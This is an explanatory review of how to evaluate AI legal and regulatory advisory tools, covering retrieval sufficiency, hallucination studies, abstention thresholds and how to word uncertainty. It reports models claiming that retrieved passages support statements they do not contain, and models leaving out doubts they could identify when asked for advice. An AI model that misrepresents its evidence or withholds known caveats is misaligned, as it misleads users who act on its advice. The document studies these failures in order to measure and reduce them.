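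Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, applied this idea to questions on Mexican financial regulation. Their working paper of October 2026 uses 191 questions, nearly all about Mexican rules on matters such as money laundering, banking and tax. The retrieval software found at least one passage for 135 of them. AI agents then compared the passages with the facts in the correct answer:

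| Passages contained | Questions |
|---|---|
| All the facts needed | 98 |
| Some of them | 13 |
| None of them | 22 |
| Not classified, because the question was defective | 2 |

Retrieval had therefore returned inadequate evidence for 35 of the 135 questions, or 26%. A developer who measures only how often retrieval returns something could miss this. An earlier change to the same system raised the number of questions with retrieved passages from 25 to 44 out of 50, but the number whose passages contained the answer rose by only one.

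When the evidence was sufficient, the choice of model made little difference. All eleven models answered between 95 and 98 of the 98 questions correctly. Ten of them got between 16 and 36 of the same questions right without the passages, so they were not simply recalling the rules from training.

The researchers examined 314 answers from nine models to the 35 questions with incomplete evidence. In 38% of these answers, the model claimed that the passages supported something they did not contain. It declined to answer in only 9%, partly because the instructions told the models always to answer. Another model labelled the answers without any human check, so the percentages are rough, but they are a good reason to test the evidence separately instead of relying on the answering model to report a gap.

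A live tool can't run the test in this form because it has no correct answer to compare with the passages. According to Hu and colleagues, the original version, by Joren and colleagues, has a language model judge whether the passages are sufficient without seeing the correct answer. But that model can make the same mistake as the tool. If it reads only the 30-day appeal rule, it may well conclude that the passage answers the question. The test is safer when the tool applies it to each item in the inventory. The tool then has to check whether the passages establish if federal agencies have an exception. The 30-day rule alone does not establish this, so the tool can search again or report the gap.

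The near-perfect scores may not carry over to other tools. No expert in Mexican regulation checked the labels, and the AI agents that assigned them could see which answers had already been marked wrong. Each question also came with at most three passages, whereas an adviser may have to combine a rule, a definition and an exemption from separate documents. Joren and colleagues found that models still made errors when the evidence was sufficient.

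### When a real citation does not support the claim

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) measured how often an AI system's citations exist and how often they support what it writes. The system decides whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate a money-laundering alert, and cites policies, customer records and transactions as reasons.

| | Citations that exist in the retrieved evidence | Sentences that the cited evidence supports |
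|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| With retrieval | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| With retrieval and further checks | 0.98 | 0.88 |

With retrieval, only 4% of the citations were invented, but the cited evidence did not support 17% of the sentences. A vendor that advertised "96% valid citations" would be accurate but would leave out the larger problem of unsupported sentences.

Even 0.83 may be too high, because the support measure only checks whether names, amounts, dates and similar details in a sentence appear in the cited evidence. If a model writes that a customer made three deposits of $9,000 to avoid a reporting threshold, the sentence could pass because the deposits are in the record, even though nothing there shows why the customer made them.

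The further checks in the last row include removing an important piece of evidence and running the model again. If the explanation doesn't change, the model probably didn't rely on that evidence. The system scored 0.57 on this test with retrieval alone and 0.76 with the further checks. The study used mainly synthetic data and did not name its models, so the gap between the two columns is more informative than the exact values.

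Lexis+ AI's list on food-stamp overpayments contains a similar fault. The researchers counted New Hampshire as a correct answer because the government's tables include it. But the reply cited a statute on a self-employment programme, with a caveat that the statute did not explicitly address food-stamp debts. The claim counts towards the accuracy score even though it would be marked as unsupported in an inventory.

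### How often legal systems with retrieval still hallucinate

The most recent figures, from August 2026, are in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026). The researchers analysed eight research systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models. The 317 test questions concerned the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and Luxembourg's civil code. The researchers split each answer into claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if the evidence did not support every claim.

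Between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers were hallucinated, depending on the system and the body of law. The best system overall, GPT-5 with keyword search, hallucinated in 8.3% of answers on the civil code and 20.1% on the GDPR. Only 1.5% of its claims about the GDPR lacked support, but its answers contained about 18 claims on average, so one answer in five still had at least one unsupported claim. Half of those answers had exactly one, which a reviewer could easily overlook among about 17 supported ones.

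The ranking of the best systems was less stable. On 142 new questions written by a legal expert, the GPT-5 system's rate on the civil code rose from 8.3% to 33.8%. A system that combined GPT-4 with a different search method now did best, at 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. The researchers emphasise that the general pattern held, with the smallest model still tending to do worst. The change in which system did best matters more to a buyer, because a vendor's result on one set of questions may not hold on the buyer's own.

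Questions with a false premise were often difficult for the systems. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. On the expert's 26 GDPR questions of this type, the systems hallucinated in 11.5% to 53.9% of answers. An inventory can help if it includes the user's assumption as a claim to check. The tool would search the full text of the GDPR for the registry requirement, find none, and correct the user.

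The paper also reports a stricter rate that should count only claims the evidence contradicts. This rate can't logically exceed the overall rate, but for the GPT-5 system on the civil code it is 16.6%, twice the overall rate. The two rates apparently don't measure the same claims against the same evidence, so the stricter figures are hard to interpret.

The range of 17 to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found for commercial tools is now mainly of historical interest. Comparing it with the August 2026 figures would not show whether the technology has improved, because the systems, questions and definitions all differ. The newer study also tested no commercial products, and its models are no longer the latest. A buyer who wants a current rate for a particular product will have to ask the vendor or measure it.

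### Whether the law warrants the claim

Most of these rates measure whether an answer matches the evidence that the tool retrieved. An answer can match it perfectly and still be wrong, for example if the tool faithfully repeats a repealed rule. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that evaluators should instead ask whether the law warrants each claim. They define warrant as a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. A claim has warrant if its source meets five conditions:

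- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies in this context.
- It is current on the date of the analysis.
- It has the legal status that the answer gives it.

In the appeal example, the 30-day rule exists and is current, but it doesn't apply to a case against a federal agency. An answer that presents a dissenting opinion or an agency's FAQ page as binding law would fail the last condition.

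Their labels are also finer than the four marks in the inventory. They divide "unsupported" into sources that cover the topic but don't address the claim and sources that are out of scope, such as a California order in a Canadian housing dispute. Another label marks unsettled law, where valid sources conflict or none decides the point. An advisory tool would benefit from all three labels because the user may need a different next step in each case, whether another search, a source from the right jurisdiction, or a lawyer's judgement.

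One objection is that experts will disagree about the labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that evaluators should record the disagreement, because a tool that presents a disputed point as settled has made an error worth counting. This reply is convincing when experts disagree about the law itself, but less so when they disagree about whether a passage supports a claim "partly" or "by inference", since that may only show that the labels are vague.

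Labelling time is a more serious difficulty. They estimate that labelling 250 questions would take 125 to 250 expert hours, and harder questions could take longer. Their evidence is also thin, because they tested the labels on just 18 answers that they had written themselves. The pilot shows that the method can separate a real citation from a warranted claim, but it doesn't measure how often commercial tools confuse the two. They accept that their case would be weaker if warrant rarely changed the results of existing tests.

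In the unemployment study, commercial tools gave answers for Virginia, Tennessee and New Hampshire that their sources did not support, and an ordinary accuracy test counted the New Hampshire answer as correct. A buyer can look for such cases without running a full benchmark. If a lawyer checked the five conditions on 50 of a tool's claims about deadlines and exemptions, the buyer would have a rough idea of how often the tool's citations fail to support its advice.

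## When to answer, qualify the answer or refer the question to a person

Once a tool has a recalibrated confidence level and has checked its evidence, it can answer, qualify the answer, or refer the question to a person. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

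p − (1 − p)L

This is better than abstaining only when

p > L/(1 + L)

| Points lost per error (L) | Answer only above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

L is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. If one missed filing deadline cancels the benefit of nine right answers, L is 9 and the tool should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

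The formula fails if a tool's stated confidence is higher than its accuracy. Suppose L is 9 and a tool states 95% confidence on a group of answers. If 95% were right, each answer would earn 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points on average. If only 80% are right, each earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point on average, whereas abstaining would score 0. After recalibration, the tool would report 80% confidence, which is below the 90% threshold, and would abstain.

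Abstaining can also be worth more or less than 0. If passing the question to a person is worth v points, the threshold becomes (L + v)/(1 + L). With L at 9, it rises to 95% if an expert's answer is worth half a point after subtracting the cost of the expert's time. It falls to 85% if v is −0.5, for example because waiting for the expert delays a product launch.

Very high thresholds are hard to check. Even if an expert marks 300 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. When an error would do 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, it may be simpler to refer every question of that kind to a person.

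### Whether leading models follow a stated threshold

A developer could write the scoring rule into the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They told the models how much credit an abstention would earn. Giving 75% credit for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentive as L = 3.

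With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But all four scored below 0 at L = 3 and L = 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A score below 0 means that a model's accuracy on the questions it answered was below the threshold. At L = 9, each model therefore got more than 10% of its attempted answers wrong, despite the instruction to answer only when it was at least 90% likely to be right.

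At L = 1 the scores were positive, and stating the rule helped. The last column of the table adds a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if a further request shows that the two answers disagree.

| Points per question at L = 1 | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
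| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The same check lowered every model's score when the prompt didn't state a rule and only right answers counted. GPT-5's score, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a check that reduces errors, which fits the theory that ordinary benchmarks reward guessing.

The experiment used default settings and obscure trivia, and newer models have come out, so its negative scores may not carry over to a tool that retrieves the relevant rules. But they do show that a model can respond to a threshold without meeting it.

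### The effect of offering an "I abstain" reply

In the preprint *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026), Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts gave the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, with and without an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires abstention to rise. Models also sometimes declined a question at a 50% threshold but answered it at 90%, which is inconsistent unless their confidence had changed. In the worst case, a model did this on 40% of its questions.

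One possible explanation is that the models couldn't estimate their own chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04, so supplying the probability was clearly not enough to make them follow the threshold. Some models also took their own view of the answer into account, so the test doesn't fully isolate the problem.

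Ordinary software followed the threshold much better than the models did. It compared the model's recalibrated confidence with each threshold and answered 46% of the questions at 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7 to 9% at every threshold. However, the software needed suitable calibration data. When a calibration map fitted on one set of trivia questions was applied to another, the software scored worse at the 75% threshold than a tool that never answered.

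Training the model to follow thresholds had mixed results. One trained model answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that share to more than 93%. A vendor that changes its prompt to shorten answers could therefore accidentally make the tool abstain much less often, and would need to test abstention again.

### Why the two experiments differ

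The leading models abstained more at higher thresholds and the small ones did not. The wording of the rule can't explain this difference, because it was the same in both experiments. The type of question probably doesn't explain it either. Moon ran four of the small models on a revised version of SimpleQA, and they too scored lower at the 75% and 90% thresholds than they would have by always abstaining. But unlike the leading models, none of them abstained detectably more at the higher threshold.

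Another possibility is that abstention had little room to rise because the "I abstain" line had already pushed it to 93% at the lowest threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, since abstention didn't rise without the line either. Abstention also rose by at most 3.4 points in four other open models that abstained on only 38 to 66% of questions with the line.

The most likely explanation is that the leading models are far more capable and reason before they answer. The evidence for this is incomplete. In three model families, the larger version responded more when told the probability of being right. But for two models with 32 billion parameters, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by only about one percentage point.

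An experiment with GPT-5 mini suggests the leading models may not have been applying the threshold either. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model questions on little-known facts and stated a payoff for each outcome. They later made it guess on the questions it had declined to answer, which showed how many errors it had avoided by abstaining.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold the payoffs imply | Errors withheld | Right answers still given |
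|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 had almost no effect. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but the model still answered many questions when abstaining would have earned 40 times as much as a right answer. It evidently responded to the size of the reward without calculating when abstaining was the better choice. In Kalai and colleagues' wording, the credit for abstaining rises with the threshold. Their models may therefore have abstained more because the credit looked larger, not because they compared their confidence with the threshold.

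Zong and colleagues also confirm that models can answer far fewer questions when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share answered fell from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini and from 96% to 0.2% for a small Llama model. A vendor can therefore make a tool abstain often by adding one line to the prompt, so a high abstention rate is not evidence that the tool abstains on the right questions.

### When the right authority is missing

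*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) tested abstention on legal authorities. It compared six ordinary generative models with four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of text. The company TypeSafe released the first of these, Jev, in September 2026.

The test uses passages from US court opinions in which a judge cites a case and adds its holding (the point of law it decided) in brackets. The test hides the holding and lists five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, that none of them is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, a similar holding from another case replaced the correct one, which made "none" the right answer.

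| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% | $0.035 |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0% | 9.5% | $0.021 |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision model) | 60.8% | 9.5% | $0.058 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (generative) | 37.8% | 4.2% | $0.659 |
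| Five other generative models | 61.6–85.6% | 2.1–7.7% | $0.065–0.234 |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the items that had a right answer. It was cautious mostly because it chose "none" more often, not because it could distinguish items with a right answer from items without one. Its probability of "none" separated the two with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.89 for pplx-decider.

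A developer can make a decision model more or less cautious by moving the threshold on this probability. When pplx-decider was set to abstain needlessly as often as Gemini did, it identified 57.7% of the items that had no correct holding, compared with Gemini's 62.2%. Gemini was therefore slightly better at that level of caution, but it cost about 55 times as much and, in this test, gave no probability on which a developer could set a threshold.

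The value of Jev's caution also depends on how often the authority is missing. It was missing for nearly a third of the test questions, and about 55% of Jev's abstentions were justified. If it were missing for only 50 questions in 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, Jev would catch 35 of the 50 but abstain needlessly on about 249 others, so only 12% of its abstentions would be justified. At its own setting, pplx-decider would catch 22 and abstain needlessly on 17. Choosing Jev would therefore prevent 13 more wrong citations but add about 232 needless abstentions, which is worthwhile only if a wrong citation does at least 18 times as much harm as a needless abstention.

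### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Combining the two kinds of model reduced wrong citations. Under the agreement rule, the tool accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider picks the same option, and otherwise sends the item to a person. Demir reports the results on 3,720 items:

| | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
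| Needless review | 3.0% | 12.7% |

The rule halved the number of wrong citations and raised computing costs by about 1%. But the last row of the table counts only reviews of items that had a correct holding. Where the holding was missing, the table counts a referral as a correct answer, although someone would still have to look for the authority. If those items are included, a person would have to work on roughly 35 to 44% of the total.

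To compare policies, Demir adds the number of needless reviews to k times the number of wrong citations. The weight k has the same meaning as L, so k = 10 corresponds to a threshold of 91%. At k = 1, where a wrong citation counts the same as a needless review, Gemini alone does slightly better than the agreement rule, but the agreement rule does better once k reaches about 1.1. At k = 5, some combination of models was best for every pair tested. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs cut wrong citations to about 2% or less but sent more than half of the items to review. These weights are illustrative, because no study has measured how bad a wrong citation is compared with a review.

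The test covers only one kind of missing authority. In practice, a case may also have been overruled, come from another jurisdiction or not exist. The generative models ran without retrieval and with little reasoning, most were cheap versions, and each type of model had only one prompt. Better settings might reduce their wrong picks. The test passages also come from public court opinions that the models may have seen in training. The results support the finding that models often pick the closest available authority when the right one is missing more strongly than they support a ranking of products.

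Firms that can't send client material to an outside service may be able to run the second model themselves. Demir trained a small open model on Jev's probabilities in 90 minutes on one workstation. It picked a wrong holding when none was right 31.2% of the time and abstained needlessly 24.6% of the time, close to Jev's rates.

### How a request for advice can suppress caution

A tool may also leave out a doubt it would have raised if the user had asked differently. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) six sets of business figures that did not prove cause and effect. In one set, companies that had adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs on average, but they might also have differed from the others in size or industry.

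When the prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationship, 92 to 100% of each model's answers named a specific reason for doubt, such as a difference between the companies. Only 7 to 18% did when it asked for management advice based on the same figures. Of the 35 cautious answers to the six advisory prompts, 34 came from the one prompt that asked how the company should judge the matter. The other five prompts assumed that the company would act, for instance by asking how to present the plan to management, and only one of the 200 answers to them was cautious.

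In a second run, Okumura followed each piece of advice with the request, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." After that, 73 to 100% of the answers included a specific reason for doubt. The models could therefore identify the problem but had left it out of their first answers.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The academic prompt and the follow-up request both mentioned causal relationships, but the advisory prompt did not, so some of the difference may come from this hint about what to look for rather than from the advisory setting. All the prompts were in Japanese, all six scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers, including its own.

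A developer shouldn't rely on doubts in the model's advice to trigger a referral. If a user asks how to tell the board that an exemption applies, the answer may never mention that it might not apply. Before drafting any advice, the tool can ask the model the neutral question "Does this exemption apply?" in a separate request, and use the answer to decide whether to refer the user's question to a person.

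### A rule with three outcomes

The following rule combines the evidence checks with the threshold:

1. If a fact is missing and the user can supply it, ask for it and start again.
2. If a decisive source is still missing, the sources conflict, the law is unsettled or the question is outside the tool's scope, refer the question, whatever the confidence level.
3. Otherwise, compare the recalibrated confidence with two thresholds. Answer above the upper one, give a qualified answer between them, and refer the question below the lower one.

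Step 2 does not use the confidence level because it may be high even when the evidence is missing. Demir cites a study in which Jev's confidence could stay high even though the input contained nothing relevant to the answer.

A qualified answer gives the likely answer, the reason for doubt and something the user should check before acting. Suppose L is 9, the check costs the user 0.4 points, and users who check find eight errors in nine. A right answer then earns 1 − 0.4, or 0.6 points. A wrong one loses the 0.4 points for the check, plus 9 points in the one case in nine where the user misses the error, or 1.4 points on average. The average result is

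0.6p − 1.4(1 − p) = 2p − 1.4

A qualified answer scores above 0 when p is more than 70%. An unqualified answer scores 10p − 9, which is higher than the qualified answer's score only when p is more than 95%. The tool should therefore answer without qualification above 95%, qualify the answer between 70% and 95%, and refer the question to a person below 70%.

When the system could only answer or refer, the threshold for answering was 90%. Adding the option of a qualified answer raises the threshold for unqualified answers and also reduces referrals. But this approach depends on users making the check. If they ignore the qualification, a qualified answer with an 80% chance of being right scores −1 point on average, the same as the overconfident answer in the first example.

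Another way to set the thresholds is to limit the error rate. The system in Atri's (2026) *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* scores contract clauses on whether they are enough to show compliance with a rule. It accepts clauses with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to a person. Atri chose the thresholds to automate as many decisions as possible while keeping the error rate at or below 2%, and the system decides 96 to 98% of clauses.

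Only about 0.6% of the clauses in the data showed compliance. Software that rejected every clause would decide them all automatically with an error rate of 0.6%, well within the limit, but would miss every compliant one. If exemptions are rare, an advisory tool could meet a similar limit by always answering that no exemption applies. A firm that limits the overall error rate should therefore also limit the share of genuine exemptions that the tool misses.

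### Counting the referrals

Before it adopts the rule, a firm should estimate how many questions it will refer. Suppose a tool receives 1,000 questions a month. For 90 of them, a decisive source is still missing after the user has supplied any missing facts, so the tool refers them under step 2. The other 910 have the following confidence levels:

| Recalibrated confidence | Questions | Share right |
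|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 97% |
| 90–94% | 110 | 92% |
| 70–89% | 120 | 80% |
| Below 70% | 80 | 50% |

The next table compares the rule with a single threshold of 90%, assuming that a referral takes an expert 20 minutes and a check takes a user 5 minutes.

| | Single threshold | Three outcomes, users check | Three outcomes, users don't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified answers | 710 | 600 | 600 |
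| Qualified answers | 0 | 230 | 230 |
| Referrals | 290 | 170 | 170 |
| Errors that users act on | 27 | 22 | 51 |
| Expert hours | 97 | 57 | 57 |
| User hours spent checking | 0 | 19 | 0 |

If users make the checks, the three-outcome rule produces fewer errors than the single threshold and saves 40 expert hours. If they don't, it produces nearly twice as many errors. A firm that doesn't know whether its users make the checks should start with the single threshold or ask users to record the result of the check before they act.

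The experts may not have 57 hours. Lowering the threshold would shorten the queue, but answering the 80 least certain questions without qualification would add about 40 errors. The firm would do better to look at why the tool refers questions. If 50 of the 90 questions with a missing source concern regulations that the document collection doesn't include, adding those regulations could remove up to 50 referrals, or about 17 expert hours a month, without letting more doubtful answers through. The tool should therefore record the reason for each referral so that the firm can count how often each reason occurs.

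## How to word uncertainty so that readers use it

A qualified answer prevents errors only if the user notices the qualification and checks the answer. Wording affects both, but wording that lowers people's trust in a tool does not always improve their decisions.

### Effects on trust and on decisions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that are hard to answer with an ordinary search, and let everyone search the web. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant that was wrong half the time. In one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but I would guess that". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

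| | No hedge | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to use the assistant (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Same final answer as the assistant | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the assistant was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 percentage points but made people less willing to use the assistant. A vendor that measures only user satisfaction might therefore drop wording that helps its users.

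Kim and colleagues conclude that the first-person form works better, but the evidence for this is weak. In a direct comparison, the two hedges differed significantly only in willingness to use the assistant. On answers that carried a hedge, the impersonal form lowered agreement more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than the first-person form did (from 79.5% to 73.4%). The hedges also appeared at random on right and wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well accurate hedging would work.

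Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from three older models were right. When people read the models' usual explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Other participants read explanations that said "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". When the researchers selected only the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

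Readers' own answers did not improve, however. They could tell that a model's answer was doubtful, but they didn't know the right one. When they rejected a model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, whereas the model's had been right 39% of the time on the same questions.

The two experiments' results probably differ because Kim's participants could look things up, while Steyvers's had to rely on their own knowledge and the model's explanation. When an advisory tool expresses doubt, it should therefore give the reader a way to resolve it, such as a source to open or a fact to confirm.

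The qualification should also be short. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Both experiments put the doubt at the start of the answer, and neither tested the same doubt at the end. The reason to put it first is practical, since a reader who stops at "yes" will miss a caveat in the fourth paragraph, as could easily happen with Westlaw AI's answer about Virginia.

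### One rating or one for each claim

A single score doesn't show which part of an answer is weak, so rating each part seems natural. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions, again with half the AI answers wrong. One group saw no scores, another saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the last saw the less certain words shaded in red.

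None of the displays made people more accurate. They answered correctly 62 to 65% of the time with scores and 66% without. Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. One participant who saw the diagram didn't check because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

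This is a reason for caution about detailed scores, but it isn't conclusive, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the scores. Villavicencio and colleagues also used scores typical of current models, which are often overconfident, and an overconfident score can reassure a reader about a wrong answer. Recalibrated scores might work better.

Readers may make better use of doubts about individual claims when the tool selects a few and suggests what to do about them. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, explains each doubt and offers possible responses. In a test where 18 people could check only part of the text, participants checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload with this system than with plain confidence cues. The study was small,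 and it tested the system's features together, so it can't show which of them helped.

In an earlier study with 12 people, Mei and colleagues found that readers' doubts aren't always about a single sentence. Someone might question one date, a whole paragraph, or two sentences that seem to contradict each other. A compliance tool that scores each sentence separately could miss a conflict between a deadline in one sentence and an exception in the next.

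*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that compares each claim in a summary with the witness's testimony and lists facts that the summary left out. In one example, a summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy. The testimony supports the amount but not the claim that the policy was life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. A lawyer can act on such a specific flag far more easily than on "70% confident". Farzi, Dietz and Lewis have not yet tested the prototype on users.

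A reasonable design gives one rating for the main conclusion, followed by only those doubtful claims that could change what the user does.

### Numbers or words

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. They did so 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% after "I'm pretty certain it's" and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact differences are uncertain.

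Some common words for uncertainty have no agreed meaning. According to the research reviewed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), some people take "possible" to mean a probability near zero, while others take it to mean one near 50%. Readers interpret "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" consistently enough for these terms to be used in a standard scale.

A number removes this ambiguity, but people often misread percentages too. One remedy is to state a frequency: "In tests, 80 of 100 answers with this score were right." The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people reason better with frequencies than with abstract percentages (cited in Atf and Lewis, 2025, *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*). Mentioning the tests also shows readers where the number comes from.

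Readers understand probability terms better when a number accompanies them. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how readers in 24 countries understood the probability terms in climate reports. They took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term narrowed this gap. A tool can add numbers in the same way by writing "likely (about 70%)".

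### What analysts, climate scientists and auditors do

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which defines a set of probability terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own set.

| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
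| Roughly even chance (ICD 203), about as likely as not (IPCC) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

An intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", but on the IPCC's scale it is "about as likely as not". A tool that uses such words therefore has to show the probability range it means by each one.

ICD 203 also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence and reasoning, and it forbids putting both ratings in the same sentence. A compliance tool following this rule might write, "The exemption is likely to apply. The evidence is weak, because it consists of one guidance note from 2019." A reader who saw "likely, with low confidence" might think the second rating cancelled the first. "Evidence" is also a better label than "confidence" for the second rating, since most users will take "confidence" to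 mean the chance that the answer is right.

The IPCC rates confidence by the quality of the evidence and the agreement between studies, and uses likelihood terms only where it can quantify the uncertainty. An advisory tool likewise needs to be able to state its confidence without giving a likelihood when the law is unsettled.

Auditors follow a standard, ISA 705, when evidence is missing. Suppose an auditor can't verify a company's stock. If the possible error is material but limited to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" the stock. If the error could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor disclaims an opinion, which means declining to give one. Either way, the report explains why in a separate section. A tool can likewise approve nine claims in a memo and withhold judgement on the tenth, instead of lowering its confidence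 in the whole memo.

A tool that copies these formats still lacks the professions' safeguards. Auditors can demand documents and question the people who prepared them, and analysts have to defend their ratings to colleagues. When a language model writes "strong evidence", the phrase may be only plausible text, so the rating should come from the evidence inventory. The IPCC's ranges also overlap (a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely"), so software that turns numbers into words needs ranges that don't.

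### A worked example: reporting a data breach

At 09:00 on Monday 9 November 2026, a firm in Ireland discovers that someone has stolen an employee's laptop, which holds the names, addresses and bank details of 1,200 customers. The next day the firm asks an advisory tool whether it must tell the data protection regulator.

A flat answer might be: "Yes. You must report the theft to the Data Protection Commission within 72 hours."

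This may be right, but it leaves out the exemption in Article 33 of the GDPR. A firm has to report a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, and good encryption can make that risk very low. The percentage in the transparent answer below is illustrative.

| Part | Answer |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Plan to report by 09:00 on Thursday 12 November. You may not need to if the laptop had strong encryption. |
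| Confidence | The 72-hour rule very likely applies (about 95%). Whether you must report depends on the missing facts, so there is no percentage for that. |
| Evidence | Article 33(1) of the GDPR and your description of the data. The tool did not search the Irish regulator's guidance. |
| Missing facts | Did the laptop have full-disk encryption? Could the thief have the password? Do you have another copy of the data? |
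| Law consulted | The GDPR as in force on 10 November 2026. A proposed 96-hour deadline is not yet law. |
| What would change the answer | Strong encryption, a safe password and a backup would probably remove the duty to report. If customers face a high risk, you must also tell them. If you only process the data for another company, you must tell that company instead. |
| Next step | Ask your IT department for the encryption record today. |

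Normally the tool should ask for a missing fact before it answers. Here it asks but also gives a provisional conclusion, because the time limit for reporting has already started. The conclusion favours reporting because an unnecessary report takes some staff time, while failing to make a required one can lead to a fine.

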